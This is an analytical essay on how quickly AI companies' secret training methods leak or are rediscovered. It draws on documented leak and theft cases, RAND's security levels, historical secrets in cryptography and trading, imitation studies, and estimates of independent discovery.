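Much of what a researcher knows about a company's current models loses its value within months. Z.ai built DeepSeek's sparse attention into a large model within five months of its publication, and DeepSeek soon replaced the original design. A recruit who remembers last year's settings may therefore know little that the new employer still needs.

Companies pay a great deal for particular people even when their inside information will be old by the time they start. Anthropic hired Jumper although he could not start for at least half a year, and DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's method almost five years earlier. Anthropic probably wanted his judgement about which problems to work on and how to approach them. That should remain useful for years, and he can use it without revealing DeepMind's secrets.

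High pay is weak evidence that a few people carry most of a company's knowledge. The $2.7 billion that Google paid to get Shazeer back reflects what it expected from him rather than what he delivered, and part of his value may have been that rivals could not hire him. Losing key people can also slow a company down, because projects depend on teams that have worked together for years. A rival that hires them could therefore catch up a little without learning anything from them.

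A secret method may stay valuable for much longer than last year's settings. If it is simple enough to explain in a few sentences, any one of the people who know it could take it to a rival. Suppose a tenth of them leave each year, which is a cautious figure given SignalFire's data, and 60% of those go to a major competitor, as they did from DeepMind. Each person then has a 6% chance of joining a competitor within a year. If n people know the method, the chance that at least one of them does so is

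1 − 0.94ⁿ,

or 46% for ten people and 95% for fifty. Joining a competitor is not the same as telling it the secret, and most people may keep their word. The calculation also assumes that people who know an important secret leave as often as everyone else. Their employer would have good reason to pay them more to stay, but competitors who suspected what they knew would also offer more.

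## How do methods leak or get stolen, and what would prevent it?

A method can also leave a company without anyone taking a new job. An intruder may copy it, an employee may take files for their own business, or the company may publish its code by mistake. All of these have happened since 2022, but there is little public proof that a stolen training method has ever helped a rival. RAND's study suggests that AI companies could make theft much harder at modest cost. Keeping out the most capable governments would cost far more and would change how researchers work.

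### Four documented cases

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Programmers were soon running the smallest version on laptops, and many people trained their own variants. Meta had already described the design, the training data and the main settings in a public paper, so the leak revealed no algorithmic insight. It may not have hurt Meta much, since in July the company released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses.

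A break-in at OpenAI came closer to spreading a method. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into an internal forum in early 2023 and took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If that was correct, the details may have gone no further. Outsiders don't know which ideas the hacker read, so they can't check whether those ideas turned up elsewhere.

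The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because it went to trial. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

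In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

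Some of this material would count as algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, which includes ways of spreading a training run over many chips. But the Justice Department lists nothing about how Google designs or trains particular models, and its account of the trial doesn't mention any of the files reaching another developer. Ding planned to use the files, but there is no public sign that he built anything.

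The case also shows how long a theft can go unpunished. Prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and officers searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, according to The Wire China. That gap of more than 19 months is far longer than the recent lag between the best closed and open-weight models.

In March 2026 an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, included a debugging file from which outsiders could rebuild the tool's source code. The code came to more than 512,000 lines, and users had copied it over 40,000 times by the time Anthropic took it down, according to *Inside Claude Code* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Days earlier the company had accidentally left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including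 a draft blog post about its unreleased model Mythos, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

The Claude Code leak spread algorithmic insights. The leaked code is a harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and manages its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among the insights that get better results from a finished model. VentureBeat (2026) reported that thousands of developers were studying Anthropic's harness within hours. They did not get Claude's weights or learn how Anthropic trains it. OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their own similar tools, so their engineers may have found little new in the leaked code.

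### How attackers could get an insight

RAND's study relies on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten filled in worksheets in their own time. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether attackers of different strengths could use each route and whether various defences would work. The researchers turned the answers into scores out of five, looked for cases where the attack scored higher than the defence, and interviewed eight of the experts about their reasoning.

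Of the 20, only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. The rest came mainly from computer security, hardware and espionage. They were well placed to judge how a company might lose a secret, but less able to judge which secrets a rival could use.

The 44 routes fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on a company's computers
- misusing login details that belong to somebody else
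- undermining the system that controls access
- getting around that system altogether
- attacks that exploit AI models or the software used to build them
- human intelligence, which means spying through people
- surveillance and other access to data or networks
- physical access to devices and buildings
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services.

RAND had already listed 38 of these routes in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Five of the six new ones depend on people seeing, hearing or remembering something. Those five would hardly help someone steal a huge file of weights, but they may be enough to steal an idea.

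The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could succeed through exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived employees, former staff and third-party software that had been tampered with. These routes take little skill because they rely mainly on the company's mistakes. The Claude Code leak happened without an attacker. The workshop participants worried most about intelligence gathering through people, including the risk that staff would say too much at a conference or a party.

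### Five attackers and five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each. The budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security skills, for several days | $1,000 | Very little beyond secure logins and monitored computers |
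| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | They share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it, over approved channels |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | They work in formal compartments, cannot use their own devices, and accept monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's help, for a year | $10 million | They need approval for foreign travel, must report personal relationships, and pass through checks when leaving secure areas |
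| 5 | 1,000 specialists with a state's help, for years | $1 billion | They work in one sealed compartment, never remotely, and may have to live on site |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice for any company with secrets. Level 3 is noticeably restrictive, but some defence contractors already work this way. Levels 4 and 5 need special buildings, vetted staff and checked suppliers, which can take years to arrange and may require a government's help. Even then, the study says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

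Level 4 also bans AI programming assistants that send data to another company. The leading developers could run their own models inside the secure area, but a smaller developer might have to give up its best tools, which would make protecting a discovery a greater burden for it.

A valuable insight could justify even the highest budgets. In one of the study's examples, a secret training recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. A government that stole it for $10 million would get an excellent return if it had the chips and engineers to use it.

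A company may reasonably choose a higher security level for its weights than for its insights. It can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while researchers need to discuss insights, write them down and build them into code every day.

### Compartmentalization and its price

The experts agreed that the main defence is compartmentalization, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. The study illustrates this with Dr Chen, an invented researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how her company's secret recipe responds to different kinds of data.

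With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company secures its systems, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, Dr Chen's manager asks the other team, and its leader sends a summary of the part Dr Chen needs. At level 3, the teams have codenames, and the company logs the summary as it passes between them.

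At level 4, two people must approve Dr Chen's request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy if it leaks. At level 5, she does not know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it to her on a physical storage device.

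This makes stealing a complicated recipe much harder. Suppose the company splits it among four compartments, and a spy has a 30% chance of getting into any one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all four parts is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081,

or less than 1%. A method that fits in a few sentences cannot be split like this, so the spy's chance remains 30%. Compartments can still limit how many people know it. Under the assumptions about job moves used earlier, cutting that number from fifty to ten would reduce the yearly chance that one of them joins a major competitor from 95% to 46%.

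Restricting access in this way slows research. Dr Chen gets an answer to the question she asked but cannot browse the recipe and notice something she had not thought to ask about. Z.ai found that latent attention worked well only after the company changed how it applied Muon. If Z.ai had kept the two methods in separate compartments, it might have taken much longer to find the problem, or might have dropped latent attention.

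Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much compartments slow work down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and warned its board about security after the 2023 break-in, discussed a slowdown of 10% in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the slowdown was worthwhile for the country as a whole, since moving at 90% speed with secrets intact is better than moving at full speed while rivals steal everything. But he expected few companies to volunteer, because a company that accepted the delay alone would fall behind its American competitors.

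A developer slowed to 90% speed makes 0.9 years' progress in a year, so it loses 1.2 months to a rival working at full speed. That is a small loss if security delays the rival's access to a major method by a year. If level 5 security halved the speed of research (a hypothetical figure), the developer would lose six months every year. Strict secrecy would then be worthwhile only if it protected something very valuable.

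The experts largely agreed that strict measures had serious drawbacks but were needed against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether protecting an insight was worth the disruption. Most of those with an intelligence background thought physical defences, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms, were essential against states, but some computer-security specialists doubted that these were necessary or worth the money.

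### Did the key breakthroughs leak to China?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He thought only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough, so a company could protect those details by vetting and monitoring those people.

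No public case shows a Chinese developer stealing an unpublished training method from an American company in the 24 months that ended in June 2026. Ding had copied his files before Aschenbrenner wrote, and the distillation that American agencies alleged in 2026 would not have revealed Anthropic's training methods. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no leak occurred, because spies do not announce their successes and a company may never notice that it has lost an idea.

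Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would be years ahead by default, with secret methods worth 10 to 100 times as much compute if they could protect them. At the growth rates used earlier for compute and methods, a tenfold advantage would put released models 11 months ahead, and a hundredfold advantage 22 months. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models since 2023 have trailed by only seven months on average, even though their developers also had less compute. So American companies probably did not keep a net advantage in methods as large as he expected.

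That alone does not prove Aschenbrenner wrong, because he expected the advantage to disappear if the secrets leaked. The history of reasoning models is better evidence against him. He thought that developers would soon run short of training text, and that methods such as reinforcement learning would get them past this "data wall". He argued that China would be stuck without the American breakthroughs. But DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement learning algorithm four months before his essay appeared, and OpenAI's head of research later credited DeepSeek with independently finding some of o1's core ideas.

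Critics of the theft explanation can also point to the original techniques that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovation, though they count distillation as part of that innovation. Chinese developers did not need a leak to build reasoning models, and their published work explains much of their progress. They also learned from American papers and products, and may have used stolen information that nobody has detected.

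Aschenbrenner was right that the leading American companies would publish less. He did not expect Chinese companies to publish so much, which let developers everywhere learn from them.

### How well do companies protect their methods now?

Companies have disclosed more about protecting model weights than about protecting methods. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 in 2024 on a weight-security scale from 0 to 4. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security, called ASL-3, to make its weights harder to steal. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave a server, which can stop someone from copying a huge file but does little against an employee who remembers a method.

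The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to information about new algorithms and products through a system of "tents". While the company was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also reportedly kept some of its technology on computers that were not connected to the internet. The limits on who could know about a project resemble parts of RAND's levels 2 and 3, while isolated computers for work on insights first appear at level 4. Outsiders cannot tell how consistently OpenAI applied these measures.

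Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not audit any company, but they think many developers probably already have the security measures of levels 1 and 2. In the story of Dr Chen, however, they label level 1 "current best practice", and at that level any employee can still read the recipe. If their estimate is right, most developers can resist amateurs and perhaps a lone professional, but not a determined insider, a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

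## How long have secret methods lasted in other fields?

Codebreakers and trading firms kept mathematical methods secret long before AI companies did. In two well-documented cases from cryptography, the discoverers had leads of between two and sixteen years. Most industrial secrets are much shorter-lived. American manufacturers surveyed in the 1980s thought that rivals generally learned how a new product worked within about a year.

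### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. Web browsers now use this method whenever they connect securely to a bank or shop.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He had been intrigued by an older American idea in which the receiver of a phone call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the caller needs no key. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes Ellis's paper as an existence proof for a thoroughly impractical scheme that needed large tables of numbers.

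Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version almost four years later. His report is dated 20 November 1973, according to a list of references on Safari Books Online. In Cocks's method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, calculates Mᴺ, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Only somebody who knows the two primes can easily recover M.

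Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper would need about N^(1/4) steps to find the prime factors of N. For a 100-digit N that is 10²⁵ steps, while the sender needs only about ten million. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor numbers, so modern keys are far longer.

In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out another method that uses powers and remainders. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a close relative of it in 1976. In their version, two people openly agree on two numbers, say 11 and 2. One secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. The first then calculates 5³ and the second 8⁴. Both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, and this becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 5 has to work out the secret powers, and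 nobody knows a practical way to do that when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared key is needed | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method based on prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
| A method based on powers | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |

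The last pair is not an exact match. Williamson's paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a method that sends the message itself between the two parties three times, whereas Diffie and Hellman's method only produces a key.

GCHQ did not reveal any of this until December 1997, when its security branch put Ellis's account on its website. The cryptographer Matt Blaze e-mailed colleagues about it that month (Blaze (1997), *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). GCHQ did not release Ellis's original papers until 2016, to accompany a speech by its director, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

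For 24 years after Cocks's report, the agency therefore hid the fact that it had been first, although anyone could read about the method in a library for the last 20 of those years. Counting from 1973 to 1997 would make Cocks's lead look at least six times as long as it was.

Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They and the other public discoverers were slow to catch up mainly because hardly anyone outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s, and those who did had no hint that a code could work without a shared key. Public researchers moved faster after 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published the idea of a public key for locking messages but had no practical way to build one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a way within about a year, while the same step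 had taken GCHQ almost four years.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from being ahead. In December 1977, after both methods had appeared in public, Ellis was still writing that the agency was considering possible applications.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The second method, differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret much longer. It is a way of attacking ciphers like the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which an IBM team designed around 1974 and the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen places and tracks how the differences change from round to round. Some patterns turn up more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key.

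In July 1990, Biham and Shamir made differential cryptanalysis public in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It also broke versions with up to 15 rounds in fewer than 2⁵⁶ operations, the number of possible keys, but it did not break the full 16-round version.

Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained in 1994 that the team had deliberately built in safeguards against differential cryptanalysis from the beginning. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, his paper, estimates that because of these safeguards an attacker would need to have more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text encrypted, or over 100 trillion eight-byte blocks. IBM therefore knew about the attack some 16 years before the public did, and so did America's National Security Agency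 (NSA), which had worked with IBM on the cipher.

Throughout that time, the published design of DES contained a clue to the attack. Anyone could look up its substitution tables, known as S-boxes, but IBM had not explained how it chose them, and some people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness there. According to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have. But researchers could hardly notice this without already knowing the attack. Anyone who tried a rough version of it on full DES would also have had little success, and might well have dropped the idea.

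Coppersmith said that publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, that would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography. The advantage was probably real, because designers who didn't know about the attack were relying on rules of thumb with no theory behind them. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir make this point about the ciphers that followed DES. An agency that knew the attack could have looked for weak ciphers among these, though no public record shows that the NSA did.

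Shamir later challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then. Coppersmith didn't answer. His silence may mean nothing, but it is a reminder that we can only date secret methods that later became public.

### Trading methods

Some trading firms have kept their methods secret for a long time, even though a private company can't classify them. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, launched its Medallion fund in 1988 and uses mathematical models to choose its trades. The firm recruited mathematicians and data experts rather than traders, and its founder's first hire was the codebreaker Leonard Baum, according to InvestmentNews.

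Renaissance has little need to explain its models to anyone because its Medallion fund invests mainly for the firm's own staff. It set up a separate fund for outside investors in 2005. Employees with savings in Medallion also have a strong reason to stay and keep its methods secret, because a trading method earns less once competitors use it.

Renaissance's secret methods may have leaked at least once. Cravath's *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), a notice from Renaissance's lawyers, says that Renaissance accused two former employees of using its secret algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for a rival, Millennium. In 2007 Millennium paid Renaissance $20 million and fired the pair, who reached a confidential settlement with Renaissance the next year. No court established what, if anything, they had taken, and outsiders don't know how well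 their system worked.

Markets change, so the firm behind Medallion has presumably had to keep replacing its models, and the fund's long history does not mean that any one method lasted for decades. The firm may have stayed ahead by finding new secret methods faster than the old ones stopped working. If so, a rival who learned last year's model would have gained only a temporary advantage.

Millennium was involved in a similar dispute in 2024. Two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left the trading firm Jane Street for Millennium in February, and Jane Street sued in April, accusing them of taking a secret strategy. It came out in court that the strategy traded Indian options and reportedly made $1 billion in 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft*. Competitors therefore learned from Jane Street's own lawsuit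 that the strategy was lucrative and which market to look in.

Millennium replied that Jane Street had suffered no harm, since its profits in India had reached a record after the traders left. The two sides were about to go to trial, and Claims Journal (2024) noted that exchanging evidence could expose more than either wanted. They settled in December on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street-Millennium Trade Secrets Fight Ends in Settlement* (2024).

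### What manufacturers told economists

Famous secrets are a poor guide to how long ordinary ones last. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly industrial technology leaks, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned its details, including how it worked, within about a year of its development.

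A rival that knows how a product works must still learn to make it. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner had already measured how long this takes for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. They counted imitation time from the start of the rival's own research until its product went on sale, which is similar to reproduction time for an AI method. Rivals had by then imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the imitation time for the other 14.

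Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Both figures varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator.

For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield found that this was often because the innovator had gained know-how from making related products and had not disclosed it in its patents. This tacit knowledge kept rivals out for a while, even when they could buy the product and take it apart.

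Together, the two studies suggest that an early leak about a company's plans can matter more than the details of the finished product. Suppose an innovator needs three years to get a product to market. A rival hears of the project after 15 months and needs 70% as long, or 25 months, to develop its copy. The copy goes on sale 40 months after the innovator began, four months behind the original. A rival that heard nothing until the launch would be 25 months behind. The 15 months and the 70% come from different samples, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate.

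Patents often failed to keep imitators out for long. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because it would have disclosed information the company was keeping secret.

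Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, asked companies in Flanders similar questions. Of the 423 firms in their sample, 65% said important research decisions had leaked to competitors and 46% said others had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. Leaks took 15 months on average, and imitation came 19 months after a product's launch.

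Information seems to have leaked no faster in 2014, when the firms answered, than in the early 1980s, despite e-mail and the internet. But the comparison is rough. The 2014 firms were small and medium-sized Belgian ones, while Mansfield studied American companies that did a lot of research. Many respondents found the questions about timing hard to answer, and only 82 gave a figure for leaks and 97 for imitation. The averages also leave out firms that reported no leak, some of which may not have noticed one.

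Published research does not always spread faster than this. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how old a company's scientific paper usually is when another American company cites it. The most common lag was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology from the same firms. A citation appears well after somebody first hears of an idea, because they have to use it and write about the result first.

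### How common is independent discovery?

Even a secret that never leaks ends when someone else makes the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions, such as calculus and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries look unique only because other researchers gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them. According to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein, Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery.

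DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 appeared at almost the same time and would fit on such a list, although both companies had already seen OpenAI's o1.

These lists prove that independent discovery happens, but we can't use them to work out how often, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They also over-represent famous discoveries, because historians look hardest for rival claims to those. And what they include depends on how loosely we define "the same" discovery. Several inventors claimed the light bulb, for example, but their lamps were not all alike.

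Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a way to count both kinds using the Protein Data Bank, the public database used to train AlphaFold. Biologists must deposit a new protein structure there before they publish it, and the entry stays hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure while both entries are hidden, neither can have copied it from the other's entry.

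Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects, or about 5%. A team that had submitted its paper faced a 3% chance that a competitor would publish first. The 822 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated this chance, putting it at 27%.

The count leaves out rivals who were further behind and gave up, the cases Merton had in mind. But other evidence also points to low rates. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies of academic papers and estimates a rate of 2–3% per project. The figure for American patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

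We can turn a yearly chance of rediscovery, p, into a lifetime for a secret. The chance that nobody else finds it within t years is

(1 − p)ᵗ.

If a secret has a 2.5% chance of ending each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, it has a 12% chance of lasting that long, and half of such secrets would end in under seven years. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. It may rise as the surrounding knowledge grows, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

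The rate is also much higher for some discoveries than for others. Scientists crowd into projects that look valuable. Hill and Stein found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy concludes that if everyone can see in advance that an idea will matter, somebody else will probably find it soon. Others may take decades to find an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

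During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact, and each side developed whole subjects that the other barely knew. Around 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody in America had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

### Secrecy by government order

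The American government can also impose secrecy on an inventor under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent (Federal Register, 2025), and the inventor may not reveal the invention. An order lasts for a year, but the government can renew it and usually does.

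At the end of September 2017, 5,784 secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The patent office had imposed 132 new orders that year and lifted 28, or about 0.5% of those in force when the year began. Most orders cover work that the government paid for, but 39 of the new ones applied to private inventors. A patent lawyer's talk, *Your patent sucks*, gives a more recent total of 6,543.

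The orders apply only to inventions for which somebody seeks a patent, so a company that keeps a method as a trade secret never receives one. They also don't stop a researcher in another country from finding the same thing. If an order has lasted 30 years, the inventor has had to keep the invention secret for that long, but others may have found it in the meantime.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

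| Secret | Who knew | What outsiders could see | People looking for it | Discoverer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Staff at GCHQ | Nothing | Very few | 2 to 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Small groups at IBM and the NSA | A strong cipher, unexplained | Few | About 16 years |
| Renaissance's methods | The firm's staff | Large profits | Many | Unknown, for any one method |
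| Typical new product | Staff, suppliers and consultants | The product itself | Direct competitors | Details known in about a year |

Secrets seem to leak more often when more people know them. In the Flemish survey, each additional outside consultant working on a firm's research was associated with a 2.4-percentage-point higher chance that the firm reported a leak. The consultants may not have caused all of these leaks, since firms with bigger projects may both hire more consultants and attract more curiosity.

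The absence of a product that reveals the method may matter even more. Neither GCHQ nor the NSA sold anything that showed its method at work, so outsiders had no reason to search for it. DES was public, but it contained a defence against differential cryptanalysis, not the attack itself. Competitors could infer from Renaissance's profits that it had good models, but not what those models were.

The size of the outside field probably explains much of the difference between the two cryptography cases. Public-key cryptography solved a problem that every large computer network would face, and drew in people like Diffie who had no connection to the agencies. Differential cryptanalysis interested only people who tried to break ciphers, and few of them worked openly before the 1980s.

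The British government kept Ellis and his colleagues silent for decades, even after this no longer protected the method. A company has to go to court to enforce secrecy, and it may reveal part of what it wants to protect there, as Jane Street did. But a government can bind only the people within its reach. Diffie and Hellman were in California, where British secrecy rules didn't apply, and Biham and Shamir were working in Israel when they ended the NSA's 16-year lead.

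## Would an efficient general learning algorithm be easier or harder to keep secret?

Methods have stayed secret longest when few people knew them and no product revealed them. Both could be true of an efficient general learning algorithm. But the algorithm might also be short enough to explain in one conversation, and anyone who understood it could afford to use it. Nobody is known to have found one, so all the evidence is indirect. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues in detail that such an algorithm exists and describes how its discovery might go. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies how to make brain-like AI safe and hopes that nobody finds the algorithm soon.

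### Byrnes's case for a simple algorithm

Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that an efficient general learning algorithm can exist. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with random connections. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah had needed. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models don't have it.

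He guesses that someone could train such a system from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of GPT-3's. One card might need many months, so he expects developers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6,700. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one.

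This guess depends on disputed ideas about what the brain computes. A commenter on the essay estimated that the brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, fifteen times as much. That much computation would have cost about $200,000 in 2025, which many universities and small companies could also afford, so Byrnes's conclusion about who could train the system doesn't depend much on which figure is right.

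He also estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over at most about two years, to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence, a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes expects so little work because a brain-like system would not learn mainly by imitation. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but he thinks this limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. He thinks that reaching the level of a skilled human is most of the work, and that developers could then go further by adding neurons, running the system faster or making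 copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for the missing details in about 100,000 published papers on how the brain works.

### What the history of language models suggests

Many people believe that progress in language models came from a long series of improvements that together saved several orders of magnitude of compute. If a new kind of AI needed a similar series, 30 person-years would not be enough. In July 2026 Byrnes responded by adding a note to his essay that points to his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which argues that the series is mostly an illusion.

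Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT study that compared transformers with older networks. He attributes a very large gain to the transformer with well-chosen settings. He estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Mixture of experts accounts for a factor of two or three, five smaller changes for less than 1.5 combined, and tricks the study left out for perhaps another two. He argues that some larger estimates count the transformer's gain many times over. Because that gain grows with scale, a developer that adopted the transformer once and then only bought more chips would appear to make algorithmic progress every year.

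As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (tuning for particular hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

By these figures, better learning methods account for just a quarter of the saving on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his explanation is possible.

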